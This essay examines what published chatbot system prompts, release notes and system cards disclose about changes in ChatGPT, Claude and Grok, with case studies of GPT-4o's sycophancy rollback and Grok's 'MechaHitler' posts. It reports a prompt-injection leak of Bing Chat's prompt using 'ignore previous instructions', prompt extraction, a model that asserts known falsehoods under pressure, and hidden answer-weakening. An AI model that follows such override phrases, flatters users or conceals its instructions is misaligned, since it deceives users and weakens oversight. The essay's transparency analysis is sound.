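# Published system prompts and model release notes after chatbot failures

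## What can change in a chatbot, and what do a system prompt and a release note reveal?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok is a language model with software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to produce a likely continuation of a given text. The software determines what text goes into the model and, in some products, which model is used. The company that runs the chatbot can change either part at any time after launch without users installing anything.

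A *regression* is a change that makes a chatbot behave worse in any respect its users or maker care about. A *rollback* replaces a faulty update with the previous version. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rolled back an update to its model GPT-4o because of *sycophancy*, meaning that the model was telling users what pleased them, even when that meant validating false beliefs or harmful plans. OpenAI then promised to announce its updates and to hold back any that made the model behave badly. In May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the instructions it gives Grok. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had been publishing Claude's instructions since August 2024. The value of these disclosures to people outside the companies depends first on how much they can reveal about a chatbot.

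A *system prompt* is text the operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. The public first learned of these prompts through leaks. In February 2023, a day after Microsoft unveiled a chatbot for its search engine Bing, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got it to print its hidden prompt by telling it to ignore previous instructions. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reported this, and Microsoft confirmed that the text was genuine. Eighteen months later, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that Anthropic had begun publishing the prompts for its chat apps in its documentation and had promised to keep them up to date.

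Companies also publish *release notes*, which are dated lists of major and minor changes to a product or model. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), an entry that changes the default model for some paying users sits just above one about a new way to pay in Vietnam. A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's testing, limitations and risks, published at a major launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions such cards only for "big new launches", not for the many smaller updates in between.

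### One question on its way to an answer

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they intend to quit their job and put their savings into a friend's café, and asks whether this is a good idea. A sycophantic chatbot will praise the idea. Whether this chatbot does so depends on every layer the question passes through.

A chatbot may first send the question to a router, a program that picks which of several models will answer. ChatGPT had one when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Fortune (2025) described an uproar among users, after which OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing. With a faulty router, the café question can get a good answer on Tuesday and a poor one on Wednesday even though the models have not changed. In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. OpenAI disclosed the change in a release note entry of 11 December, which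 Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) cited. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* nevertheless said OpenAI had "quietly removed" the feature. Both accounts are fair, since most users may never see an entry in a long list.

A published prompt can also incidentally reveal routing. Anthropic's Fable models hand queries on some topics to Claude Opus 5 as a safeguard against misuse. The prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Opus 5 the information to explain this to a confused user, including the company's figure that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

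A company can also change a chatbot's settings, such as reasoning effort, which is roughly how long the model works on a problem before it replies. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium, because at the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent, although the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* records that the company reversed the decision on 7 April.

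Next, software puts the system prompt in front of the question. Companies use these prompts partly to patch habits that training has left in the model, so the patches also give outsiders clues about the weights. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, the technology writer Drew Breunig (2026) compared two successive Claude prompts and found a new line against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". He calls it a hot fix, and supposes that the habit was hard to train out or that someone reported it too late.

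It is harder to tell from a prompt how much a line matters. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt asking for final responses of at most 100 words, unless the task required more, and at most 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models, and it removed the line four days after adding it. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's prompt, but if it had, a reader would probably have missed the problem, as Anthropic's own testers did.

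Developers who build on a model write their own system prompts, but even they may not see all the text the model receives. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, which lets other people's software use the model. It gave the correct date, though he had not supplied it. It did so again, in French, when his system prompt contained only an instruction to speak French. Evidently, the model was receiving some other text before his.

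The system prompt comes with tool descriptions, which tell the model what each tool (such as web search or a calendar) does and when to use it. For the café question, they may determine whether the chatbot looks up how often new cafés fail or answers from memory. They can also take up most of the prompt. In May 2025 Breunig examined a Claude prompt that an outsider had extracted from the chatbot. It was 16,739 words long and described 14 tools. Nearly 80% of it concerned tools, including more than 1,700 words on searching Google Drive.

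Anthropic leaves much of this out of what it publishes. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its ability to end a conversation, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model gave detailed rules for it and attributed them to blocks of text that depend on which features are on. A model's report of its own instructions is weak evidence by itself, because models make things up. But this report is consistent with Anthropic's *System prompts*, which says that the published text is one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions.

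Code then gathers the other text the model will read: earlier turns of the chat, uploaded files, search results or, for Grok on the social network X, other people's posts. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, xAI blamed Grok's extremist posts of July 2025 on an update to this kind of code, "independent of the underlying language model". A fault in this code can also remove text. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change that should have made Claude Code discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude Code kept working on the task but lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users complained of forgetfulness and repetition until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

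The company may add more text during a chat. The Opus 5 prompt of November 2026 names six reminders that Anthropic may send when a classifier (a program that sorts messages, for instance by risk) flags a message or some other condition holds. Anthropic appends one of them, for long conversations, to the user's own message. So after an hour of chat, the model may receive the café question with added text that the user did not write. The prompt gives the purpose of only the long-conversation reminder, and it does not include the wording of any of the six.

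All this text goes to the model, whose weights are the result of two stages of training. The first is the initial language training. The second, *post-training*, shapes the model's manner and judgment through examples and reward signals. OpenAI says it trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then has the model write its own responses, rates them, and adjusts the weights to make responses like the higher-rated ones more likely and responses like the lower-rated ones less likely. A *reward signal* is a score of this kind. OpenAI combines many of them, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and how much each one counts shapes the model's behaviour.

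A very small training decision can change the café answer. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses. If training gives somewhat more weight to a signal based on thumbs-up clicks, encouraging answers score somewhat better, and the model leans towards them in every conversation without any new instructions. GPT-4o went through five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, each with new post-training and all under the same model name.

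The table sets out what each kind of document can show about these layers when the company writes it in good faith.

| Layer | Published system prompt | Release notes | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing between models | Sometimes, that rerouting exists | A new rule, if the company lists it | Safeguards planned at launch |
| Settings such as reasoning effort | Nothing, as a rule | A new default, if the company lists it | At most, the settings used in testing |
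| System prompt | Exact wording of the version published | Seldom more than the fact of a change | How the model responds to prompts in tests |
| Tool descriptions | Only what the company includes | The arrival of a new tool | Risks found in tests with tools |
| Code that assembles context | Nothing | A repair, once the company has made it | Nothing about later changes |
| Reminders during a chat | Names, perhaps a purpose | Usually nothing | Little |
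| Model weights | Hints, in lines that correct a habit | A new model or update, briefly | Test results at launch, not after later updates |

System cards give the most direct evidence about the weights, because they report how a model behaves in tests. For example, Anthropic disclosed at launch that its model Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false. Claude's system prompt would not have revealed this. A company can publish its prompt word for word, and readers still won't see most of what shapes the café answer.

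Published prompts let readers compare versions exactly. Breunig's *diff*, a line-by-line comparison of two versions of a text, shows that Anthropic deleted a passage telling Claude not to encourage people to keep talking to it. The diff doesn't show why, but Breunig suggests that at best the passage had led to abrupt endings, and at worst it had reduced usage. Anthropic also says it has cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, but outsiders can't check what was removed because they have no official copy.

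### Warning, detection and diagnosis

How useful a disclosure is to outsiders also depends on when it arrives. It is a *warning* if it reaches them before a change does harm, so that they can object or avoid the chatbot. It serves *detection* if it helps them notice a harmful change while the harm is happening, and *diagnosis* if it explains afterwards what went wrong. A company can gain a reputation for openness by publishing good diagnoses, even if it never warned anyone.

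The system card that Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 came close to being a pure warning. It mentioned a safeguard that would weaken the model's answers to some requests about developing advanced language models, in a way "not visible to the user", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Users could hardly have detected the safeguard from the chat, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like a mediocre one. Readers of the card protested, and two days after the release Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologized and decided to make the safeguard visible. Because the card came out with the model rather than before it, some users may have encountered the safeguard before they learned of it.

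The company can also act on a warning from its own staff. A problem is *launch-blocking* if it is reason enough under the company's rules to stop a release, in which case the public never encounters it.

To detect a change from published documents, somebody has to compare them, and they must be current to the day. Willison automatically checks Anthropic's published prompts for changes once a day. For layers without a published text, outsiders have to use a *behavioural test*, in which they repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and compare the answers across versions or dates. Asking the café question a hundred times every week could reveal a drift towards flattery caused by any layer, but it would not identify which one.

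Diagnosis can be hard even for the developer, as the Claude Code troubles of spring 2026 show. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March. At first it could not reproduce the faults, and it struggled to tell the reports from normal variation in user feedback. In its account of 23 April, it traced the faults to the lower effort setting, the bug that discarded reasoning and the word limit in the prompt. Each had affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. As Willison (2026) remarked, the faults were in the software around the models rather than in the models themselves.

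An earlier notice would have done little about two of the causes, since Anthropic did not know of the bug and believed the word limit was harmless. But Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting inside the product and given its reasons, so users knew what to object to and got the change reversed in about a month.

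## What does Anthropic publish, and what does it leave out?

On 26 August 2024 Anthropic added the system prompts for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its public documentation, each dated 12 July 2024. Willison noted at the time that the page held only these initial versions and that Anthropic promised to update it as the prompts changed. Alex Albert, Anthropic's developer relations lead, announced the practice on X. According to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*, he said the notes would cover Claude's website and phone apps, and that the updates would not apply to the API.

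Anthropic began the archive as documentation, not in response to an incident. It started eight months before OpenAI's sycophantic update, and an Anthropic researcher, Amanda Askell, had already gone through Claude's prompt in detail in March 2024. Each entry is a date followed by a prompt. Anthropic doesn't mark or explain what it has added or cut since the previous entry.

Anthropic occasionally includes a reason in the prompt because the model needs it. In August, Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the Opus 5 prompt about US export controls, which had led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 June to 1 July. Anthropic explains in the passage that these events came after Claude's training data ends, so Claude knows of them only from this notice and shouldn't deny them. Most changes come with much less explanation than this one.

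### Making a change history

Finding a changed sentence by eye in a prompt of several thousand words is slow. In April 2026, *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) described a faster way. Willison had Claude Code split Anthropic's single long page into a file for each model and store the files in Git, which programmers use to keep successive versions of a text. Git can show which words differ between two versions and when a line was added. Since the prompts already existed, he back-dated each version to the date Anthropic had given it.

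By September Anthropic had replaced the long page with an index and a separate page for each model. Willison had Claude Fable 5.1 build a better version of his history. One set of files shows how the prompt changed from model to model within a family, such as Opus. Another shows what Anthropic changed in a single model's prompt while that model was in use. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, summarises every change in a few bullet points, and people can subscribe to the summaries as a feed. Willison chose Luna partly because it is cheap, but mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own prompts, since their content might affect its opinions.

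The summaries are useful even to him. His own commentary on the Fable 5.1 prompt didn't mention that Anthropic had deleted the rule against encouraging people to keep talking to Claude, but Luna's summary of the same change did.

GitHub user jsynowiec analysed the archive in *Evolution of Claude System Prompts* and found that the most advanced instructions about behaviour first appear in the prompts for Opus. They reach Sonnet, the mid-sized model, within one or two revisions, while Haiku, the small model, gets a shorter and simpler version. At the time of the analysis, the prompts ran to 150 lines for Opus 4.7, 122 for Sonnet 4.6 and 107 for Haiku 4.5. Someone who reads about a new safety rule for "Claude" may therefore be using a model whose prompt has never included it.

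### Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, ten weeks after Opus 4.6. Two days later, Willison (2026) compared their system prompts in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. A reader can explain some of the differences much better than others.

One deletion is easy to explain. The old prompt included a line stating that Donald Trump was the president of the United States and had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. According to Willison, Claude would deny this without the line, because its knowledge stopped too early and it knew that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. The new model's reliable knowledge runs to January 2026, so it should not need the line, and readers can check that date in the new prompt.

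Another deletion takes more guesswork to explain. Anthropic cut a line against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and Willison presumed that the new model had lost the habit of using them. The later entries in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) fit his guess, since none restores the line. (Anthropic translates the headings of its prompt pages, here into Indonesian, but leaves the prompts in English.) In September the same line appeared in the prompt for Fable 5.1. Breunig, who was comparing Fable 5.1 only with Fable 5, read it as a late fix for that model. Given the longer history, it looks more like the old habit had returned and Anthropic reused its earlier fix.

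The additions are harder to explain. A new rule lets Claude refuse to give a one-word answer to a question about a contested issue or person. Anthropic writes only that Claude can explain why a short answer wouldn't be appropriate. Willison explains that people like to force a chatbot into a yes or no on something controversial and then post the screenshot. A reader who didn't know this would miss the most likely reason for the rule.

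Anthropic also greatly expanded the section on child safety. Once Claude has refused a request for child safety reasons, it must now treat everything else in the conversation with extreme caution. A new passage forbids precise diet or exercise numbers anywhere in a conversation with someone who shows signs of disordered eating, because such details could encourage the disorder. That reason doesn't explain why Anthropic added the rule in April 2026. Internal tests, a complaint or a real case of harm might have prompted it.

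### Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

The prompts in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) are dated 9 June and 1 September. The most conspicuous difference is a long new section on copyright. Claude may no longer reproduce any part of a song lyric, a poem or a passage from a book or article. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, provided Claude knows the date without relying on the user's word. The ban also covers melodies written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time while calling the song their own. That last case is specific enough to suggest that somebody had tried it, but the prompt doesn't identify anyone.

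Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence, because the section appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics. His guess is reasonable, but only the timing supports it. The 1 September entry in Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps announces the new models and points to a blog post, but doesn't mention the prompt.

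The rule may also not have been new. The June prompt for Fable 5 already listed an unpublished reminder called "ip_reminder", and "ip" presumably stands for intellectual property. Anthropic may have been restricting lyrics in some chats before September in ways that readers of the archive could not see. In that case, the lawsuit might explain why the rule became stricter or more general, but not why it exists.

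The rest of the section covers pictures that Claude draws by writing code, which may not show known characters or logos. Anthropic gives the legal reason that a character is itself protected, so a new pose or colour scheme doesn't make the drawing original. In one example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison supposed that the problem was new because Fable had only now become good enough at drawing.

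He also typed in the parent's request and got nearly the same answer, axolotl included. The close match shows that the rule works. It is also good evidence that the model in his chat was given the published text, or something very like it, which readers can seldom confirm. The archive is most useful for comparisons like this one, which gives a parent who got a hedgehog in August and an axolotl in September a correct account of what changed.

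Deletions are harder to interpret, because the published text doesn't show whether Anthropic abolished a rule or moved it. Under the Fable 5 prompt, Claude could end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention this ability, but Willison got unpublished rules for it from the model. They were more lenient than the old ones, with several attempts to redirect the user before the warning. If the model's account is accurate, Anthropic had moved the instructions to an unpublished part of the prompt and rewritten them. Someone who read only the published prompt would conclude that Anthropic had removed the ability or was discouraging its use.

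Breunig suggested that the deleted passage about over-reliance might have hurt usage. But Anthropic could have moved that passage too, which limits what we can conclude from its deletion. The deletion also looks less drastic because Fable 5.1's prompt still has a line saying that Claude doesn't ask people to stay once they are ready to leave, and none of the three published prompts for Opus 4.7 ever contained the passage. Neither fact explains why Anthropic removed it from Fable's prompt.

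Anthropic published its reason for some lines in a separate document, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. There it reported regressions in how the model responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It said that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with these problems. The Fable 5 prompt has passages on self-harm that Opus 4.7's lacked in April. One tells Claude not to agree that a person's bad experience with a crisis service means all future help will fail. Readers can infer the connection by comparing the two documents, but Anthropic doesn't say which lines it added to address the problems.

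Anthropic's prompt updates don't apply to the API, so a company building its own chatbot on Fable 5 would have got the regressions without these lines, unless it wrote its own. In September, Anthropic added another line saying that Claude must not tell someone that self-harm works or helps, even if the person says so first. Breunig assumes that Anthropic also trains the model on such rules, and sees the line as an extra nudge against the model's trained tendency to please.

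### Changes to a model already in use

Anthropic announces new models, but it also edits the prompts of existing ones, which changes how the chatbot behaves without changing its name.

On 19 November 2025 Anthropic added a passage to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that lets Claude insist on kindness and dignity, and not apologize, when people are unnecessarily rude. The passage also appeared in the prompt for the newer Opus 4.5, and Willison (2025) quoted it a few days later. People who were often rude to Haiku might have noticed that it apologized less after the change, but they could have found the reason only in the archive of prompts.

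When Willison described the page for Haiku 4.5 in September 2026, he mentioned an original prompt of 15 October 2025 and an updated one of 18 January 2026, but no entry for November. He may have skipped it. If the entry is gone, the archive is less complete than it looks, and any history later built from it would lack that entry too.

Anthropic made a much larger revision to the Opus 4.7 prompt on 30 October 2026, more than six months after the model's release. Much of it only rewords the prompt to save space, but several changes matter. Anthropic added a "default stance" under which Claude declines only when helping would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm, and not because a request is edgy or uncomfortable. It also spelled out that the ban on helping with weapons covers conventional ones too, and that Claude should judge a conversation as a whole rather than message by message.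 Because Anthropic loosened one rule and tightened another, it would take a behavioural test to find out whether Opus 4.7 refused more often in November than in September.

The revision also cut a section telling Claude to make a reasonable attempt at an underspecified request before asking questions. Willison had highlighted it as new in April. A sentence elsewhere keeps part of that instruction.

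The most serious addition concerns children's medicine. When a parent asks about the dose of an over-the-counter product, Claude must now rely on the label and, if it doesn't know the child's age or weight, ask for both. If it can't search the web or can't find the label, it must not give a number from memory and must instead send the parent to the label's chart, a pharmacist or a doctor. Anthropic notes that a small error can do real harm to an infant or toddler.

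That was equally true in April, when the prompt had no such rule. Anthropic may have added the rule because Claude had given wrong doses, or because someone there had thought of the risk. A parent who had asked in the summer would have good reason to want to know which. The archive shows when the rule appeared, which helps in diagnosing a failure, but that came too late to warn anyone who had already acted on a wrong dose.

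On 9 November, ten days later, Anthropic edited the Opus 4.7 prompt again. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show that it launched Fable 5.2 the same day, and most of the edit updates the names of the newest models. The edit also changed a sentence about how Fable differs from Mythos, the version of the same model that Anthropic offers only to approved organizations. In October, the sentence said that Fable had additional safety measures for biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D" (research and development of large language models). The November version no longer mentions LLM R&D.

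A safeguard on that subject had angered readers of the Fable 5 system card in June. Anthropic may have dropped the safeguard from Fable 5.2, extended it to Mythos so that the safeguard no longer distinguishes the two models, or merely shortened the sentence. Anyone can find the change in a remark about other products in an older model's prompt, but the prompt doesn't show which explanation is right.

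### What is missing

Anthropic's prompt archive has never covered the API. It also omits tool descriptions, which in April 2026 Willison called arguably even more important than the prompt for getting the most out of the Claude app. He obtained a list of 23 tools, with descriptions, by asking Claude for an exact copy.

Anthropic also hasn't published the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its desktop app for office work. Outsiders have had to recover Claude Code's from the running program. In September 2025, *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared recovered copies of the old and new versions and found that the system prompt had shrunk from 188 lines to 169, and the text about tools from 869 to 851. A year later, Willison still listed both products' prompts as unpublished. Anthropic has, however, given a reason for changing Claude Code's prompt, which it doesn't do for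 the chat app prompts it publishes. The Decoder quotes Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, explaining that the company made its large cut to the prompt because the newer models work better with fewer instructions and examples tend to constrain them.

The release notes for the Claude apps don't reliably fill these gaps. In a post collected under *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison complained that Anthropic added two major features to the apps in the summer of 2025 with no documentation beyond short announcements on Twitter. He had to work out what they did himself.

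The broadest omission is in the chat apps' own prompts, because the archive holds only one of several versions of the core prompt. Anthropic admits this in a copy of its index page from 29 November 2026. A copy from 27 October, at another address on the same site, lacks the statement, so Anthropic probably added it between those dates. In 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* described the archive as the latest default system prompts in use in its web and mobile apps, which a reader could fairly have taken to mean the prompts that nearly all users got.

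Anthropic doesn't say what share of chats the published version covers. It excludes every chat with web search on and an unknown number of those with it off, so the share could be large or small. Anthropic also doesn't say when it began using several versions. It deserves credit for admitting that it does, which corrected an impression that made the archive look better than it was, but the admission came more than two years after it began publishing prompts.

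The versions probably share much of their text. The passage on children's medicine includes instructions for when web search is available, which suggests Anthropic wrote it for chats with search as well as those without. Still, a change made only to an unpublished version would not appear in the archive or in Willison's history.

Breunig compared a prompt that an outsider extracted from Fable 5.1 with the equivalent for Fable 5 and found edits to sections that the official pages don't include. In the web search instructions, Anthropic had replaced a scale (one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task, five to ten for deeper research) with advice to use as many calls as a good answer needs. Breunig thinks the older model may have followed the numbers too literally.

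Another edit changes which financial details Claude treats as sensitive. The old list included income, debts and credit scores. The new one adds an exemption for rent, mortgage and loan payments, which Claude may store. Breunig sees this as a hint of what people increasingly use Claude for. The edit also affects their privacy more directly than a rule about song lyrics does, but the official Fable 5.1 page doesn't mention it. The extracted text is unofficial, so nobody outside Anthropic can be sure that it is complete or exact.

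Anthropic can also send Claude any of six reminders during a chat, but it publishes only their names. The names, which are the same in the Opus 4.7 prompts of April and November 2026, suggest that the reminders concern images, cybersecurity, ethics, intellectual property, long conversations and a "system warning". Anthropic could rewrite all six without changing the published archive. In the prompts, it promises never to send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions or conflicts with its values. That promise would still allow a reminder that made Claude more suspicious or less willing to help, which many users would call a regression.

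Some secrecy here may be sensible. In the Fable 5 prompt's child safety section, Anthropic tells Claude to give the principle behind a refusal, not what triggered it, because describing the boundary teaches people how to get around it. The same argument could apply to a warning about cyberattacks. The argument is weak for the long-conversation reminder, which Anthropic says is only meant to help Claude keep following its instructions.

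## What did xAI's published prompts show when Grok failed?

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after its second scandal in three months over an instruction in the prompt. The first scandal came to light without any official copy. In February 2025 users noticed that Grok had orders to ignore "sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The Verge's *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’* attributes the change to an employee, on the word of Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering. Babuschkin wrote on X that the employee had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

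Users could find the instruction because xAI did not stop Grok from reciting its prompt. Babuschkin called this deliberate, writing "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason" in a post he has since deleted. Willison quotes the post from a screenshot in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. This openness let outsiders detect one harmful change three months before xAI published any prompts.

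xAI removed the instruction, but Grok's answers didn't fully recover. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), tests in April showed that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also steering the model in other ways, such as further training. A more innocent possibility is that Grok had found different sources, since it searches the web and X before it answers. In neither case would the prompt have explained the change.

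At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the @grok bot, which replies to people who tag it on X. For a few hours the bot kept bringing up "white genocide", a far-right claim about the killing of white farmers in South Africa, even when people asked about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match. The next day Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the same edit, which reportedly told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives".

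xAI's statement of 16 May blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". That describes the instruction without quoting it. The wording that circulated came from Grok, which is weak evidence, and xAI restored the earlier prompt before it published any.

The company also made three promises, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, which is the only promise outsiders can check for themselves. It would also add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, as someone had just done, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

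GitHub is a website for sharing files kept in Git, the program Willison used for his history of Claude's prompts. A *repository* is a project's files together with their history, and each saved change, or *commit*, comes with a time and a diff. Readers of xAI's prompts therefore had from the start the kind of change history that Willison had to build for Anthropic's. The repository also covered more products. By November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), it held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the @grok bot and a feature called Grok Explain, as well as the text xAI puts before requests sent through its API.

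In May, Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for xAI to be open about its other means of control, which would have included training. xAI had promised to publish only the prompts.

### The weekend before 8 July 2025

In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that recent political violence had come more from the right than from the left. He said he would have the model retrained and asked people on X for "politically incorrect" facts to train it on. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference.

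Grok's answers changed before anything new appeared in the repository. Ha (2025) reported the change on Sunday 6 July in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*. In one answer, Grok claimed that Jewish executives dominated the big film studios and that critics tied this to "progressive ideologies". On Saturday, it had also blamed deaths in the Texas floods on cuts by Musk and Trump to the weather services, adding "Facts over feelings". So the weekend's answers were provocative, but they didn't all lean the same way politically.

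xAI changed the public prompt at 7:01 that Sunday evening, US Eastern time. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* quotes the new lines. For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, Grok was to search widely and "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It was not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Two further instructions kept this from users: Grok had "no need to repeat" the point about the media, and was never to mention its instructions unless directly asked. A user who got a slanted answer would have had little reason to suspect an instruction behind it. Anyone who looked at GitHub could read it.

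Journalists soon looked at the published prompts. Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a 'politically incorrect' chatbot* (2025) was online in India by 2:26 on Tuesday morning, Eastern time, when it was still Monday 7 July in California. The Verge's article had appeared by 6:00 that morning, when Political Wire's *Musk’s AI Model Updated to Be More ‘Politically Incorrect’* (2025) summarised it. The Verge probably published it on the Monday, since it covers the weekend's posts in detail and none of what followed on Tuesday. It also includes a remark in brackets, which proved important, that xAI might have made other changes it hadn't published.

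On Tuesday 8 July the @grok bot praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic slurs and called itself "MechaHitler". In some cases nobody had steered it towards the subject. xAI paused the bot's replies that evening.

That day, xAI also deleted the line about politically incorrect claims, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. A partisan blog post, *How Grok was Freed*, reproduces the diff, which shows seven lines reduced to six, with that line removed. xAI kept the instruction to assume that the media are biased.

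At this point, the repository seemed to show that a new line in the prompt had caused the failure. xAI had added the line on Sunday, Grok had gone wrong on Tuesday, and xAI had deleted the line the same day. On 10 July, Willison similarly wrote that his "best guess" was that the two new lines were the root of the problem.

Late on Friday 11 July, xAI published a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to xAI, a change to code "upstream" of the bot at about 11 pm California time on 7 July added old instructions to what the model received, and they stayed there for 16 hours. xAI said it had run a series of ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour stopped, and had found three responsible. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically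 correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of the post it was answering and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

Willison checked the repository and found that it had never contained the blamed instructions. He corrected his earlier post and wrote that xAI's manual way of updating the repository was "clearly not adequate for the job". He wanted the repository to update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt.

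Even publishing the prompt file automatically might not have been enough. If the upstream code had then added the old instructions from somewhere else, the published file would still have looked harmless. Readers would have needed the final text that the code put together from all its parts. For a bot on X, that text includes other people's posts, which xAI would have had to remove before publishing it.

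### What caused the posts?

The timing makes it hard to blame the published line alone. It was public for 31 hours before the upstream change, and the outbreak came after that change. The wording is also fairly mild. It asks for substantiated claims, and the same prompt told Grok to answer in a "clear, direct, and formal manner", which is a poor description of MechaHitler. (The time of a commit doesn't show when the new text reached users, though, because xAI updated the repository by hand. Fortune's report dates the change to Monday rather than Sunday.)

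The line probably did affect Grok's politics. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, traced the shift to the new prompt. He considered its wording more aggressive than that of an update two months earlier, which had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The New York Times later tested Grok and also found a move to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. For this milder regression, the repository worked much as xAI had promised. Outsiders saw the change, compared it with the previous version and offered a plausible cause within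 two days.

The unpublished instructions fit the extremist posts better, and the timing fits too. A bot that reflects the tone of the post it is answering will be offensive in an offensive thread, and when people saw what Grok would say, many presumably tried to get more of it. xAI's account is also more credible because xAI had some reason not to give it, since doing so meant admitting that the repository had left out the most important text.

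But this explanation rests on xAI's own tests. The company released Grok 4 on 9 July, during the scandal, and had an interest in the cause being something other than its models. Mirroring also explains the unprompted Nazi references less well than the ones users provoked. xAI identified three lines of the old instructions as the cause, but did not give outsiders what they would need to repeat its ablations: the rest of those instructions, the code and the model as it was that day.

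The unpublished instructions got in through the upstream code, so the two explanations are compatible. xAI called the instructions "deprecated", a programmer's word for something retired but not yet removed. If xAI had used them at any time after it began publishing in May, they should have appeared in the repository's history. Either xAI had retired them before then and left them in the code, which would be ordinary carelessness, or the repository was already incomplete before July, which would mean that readers had been looking at an unreliable record from early on.

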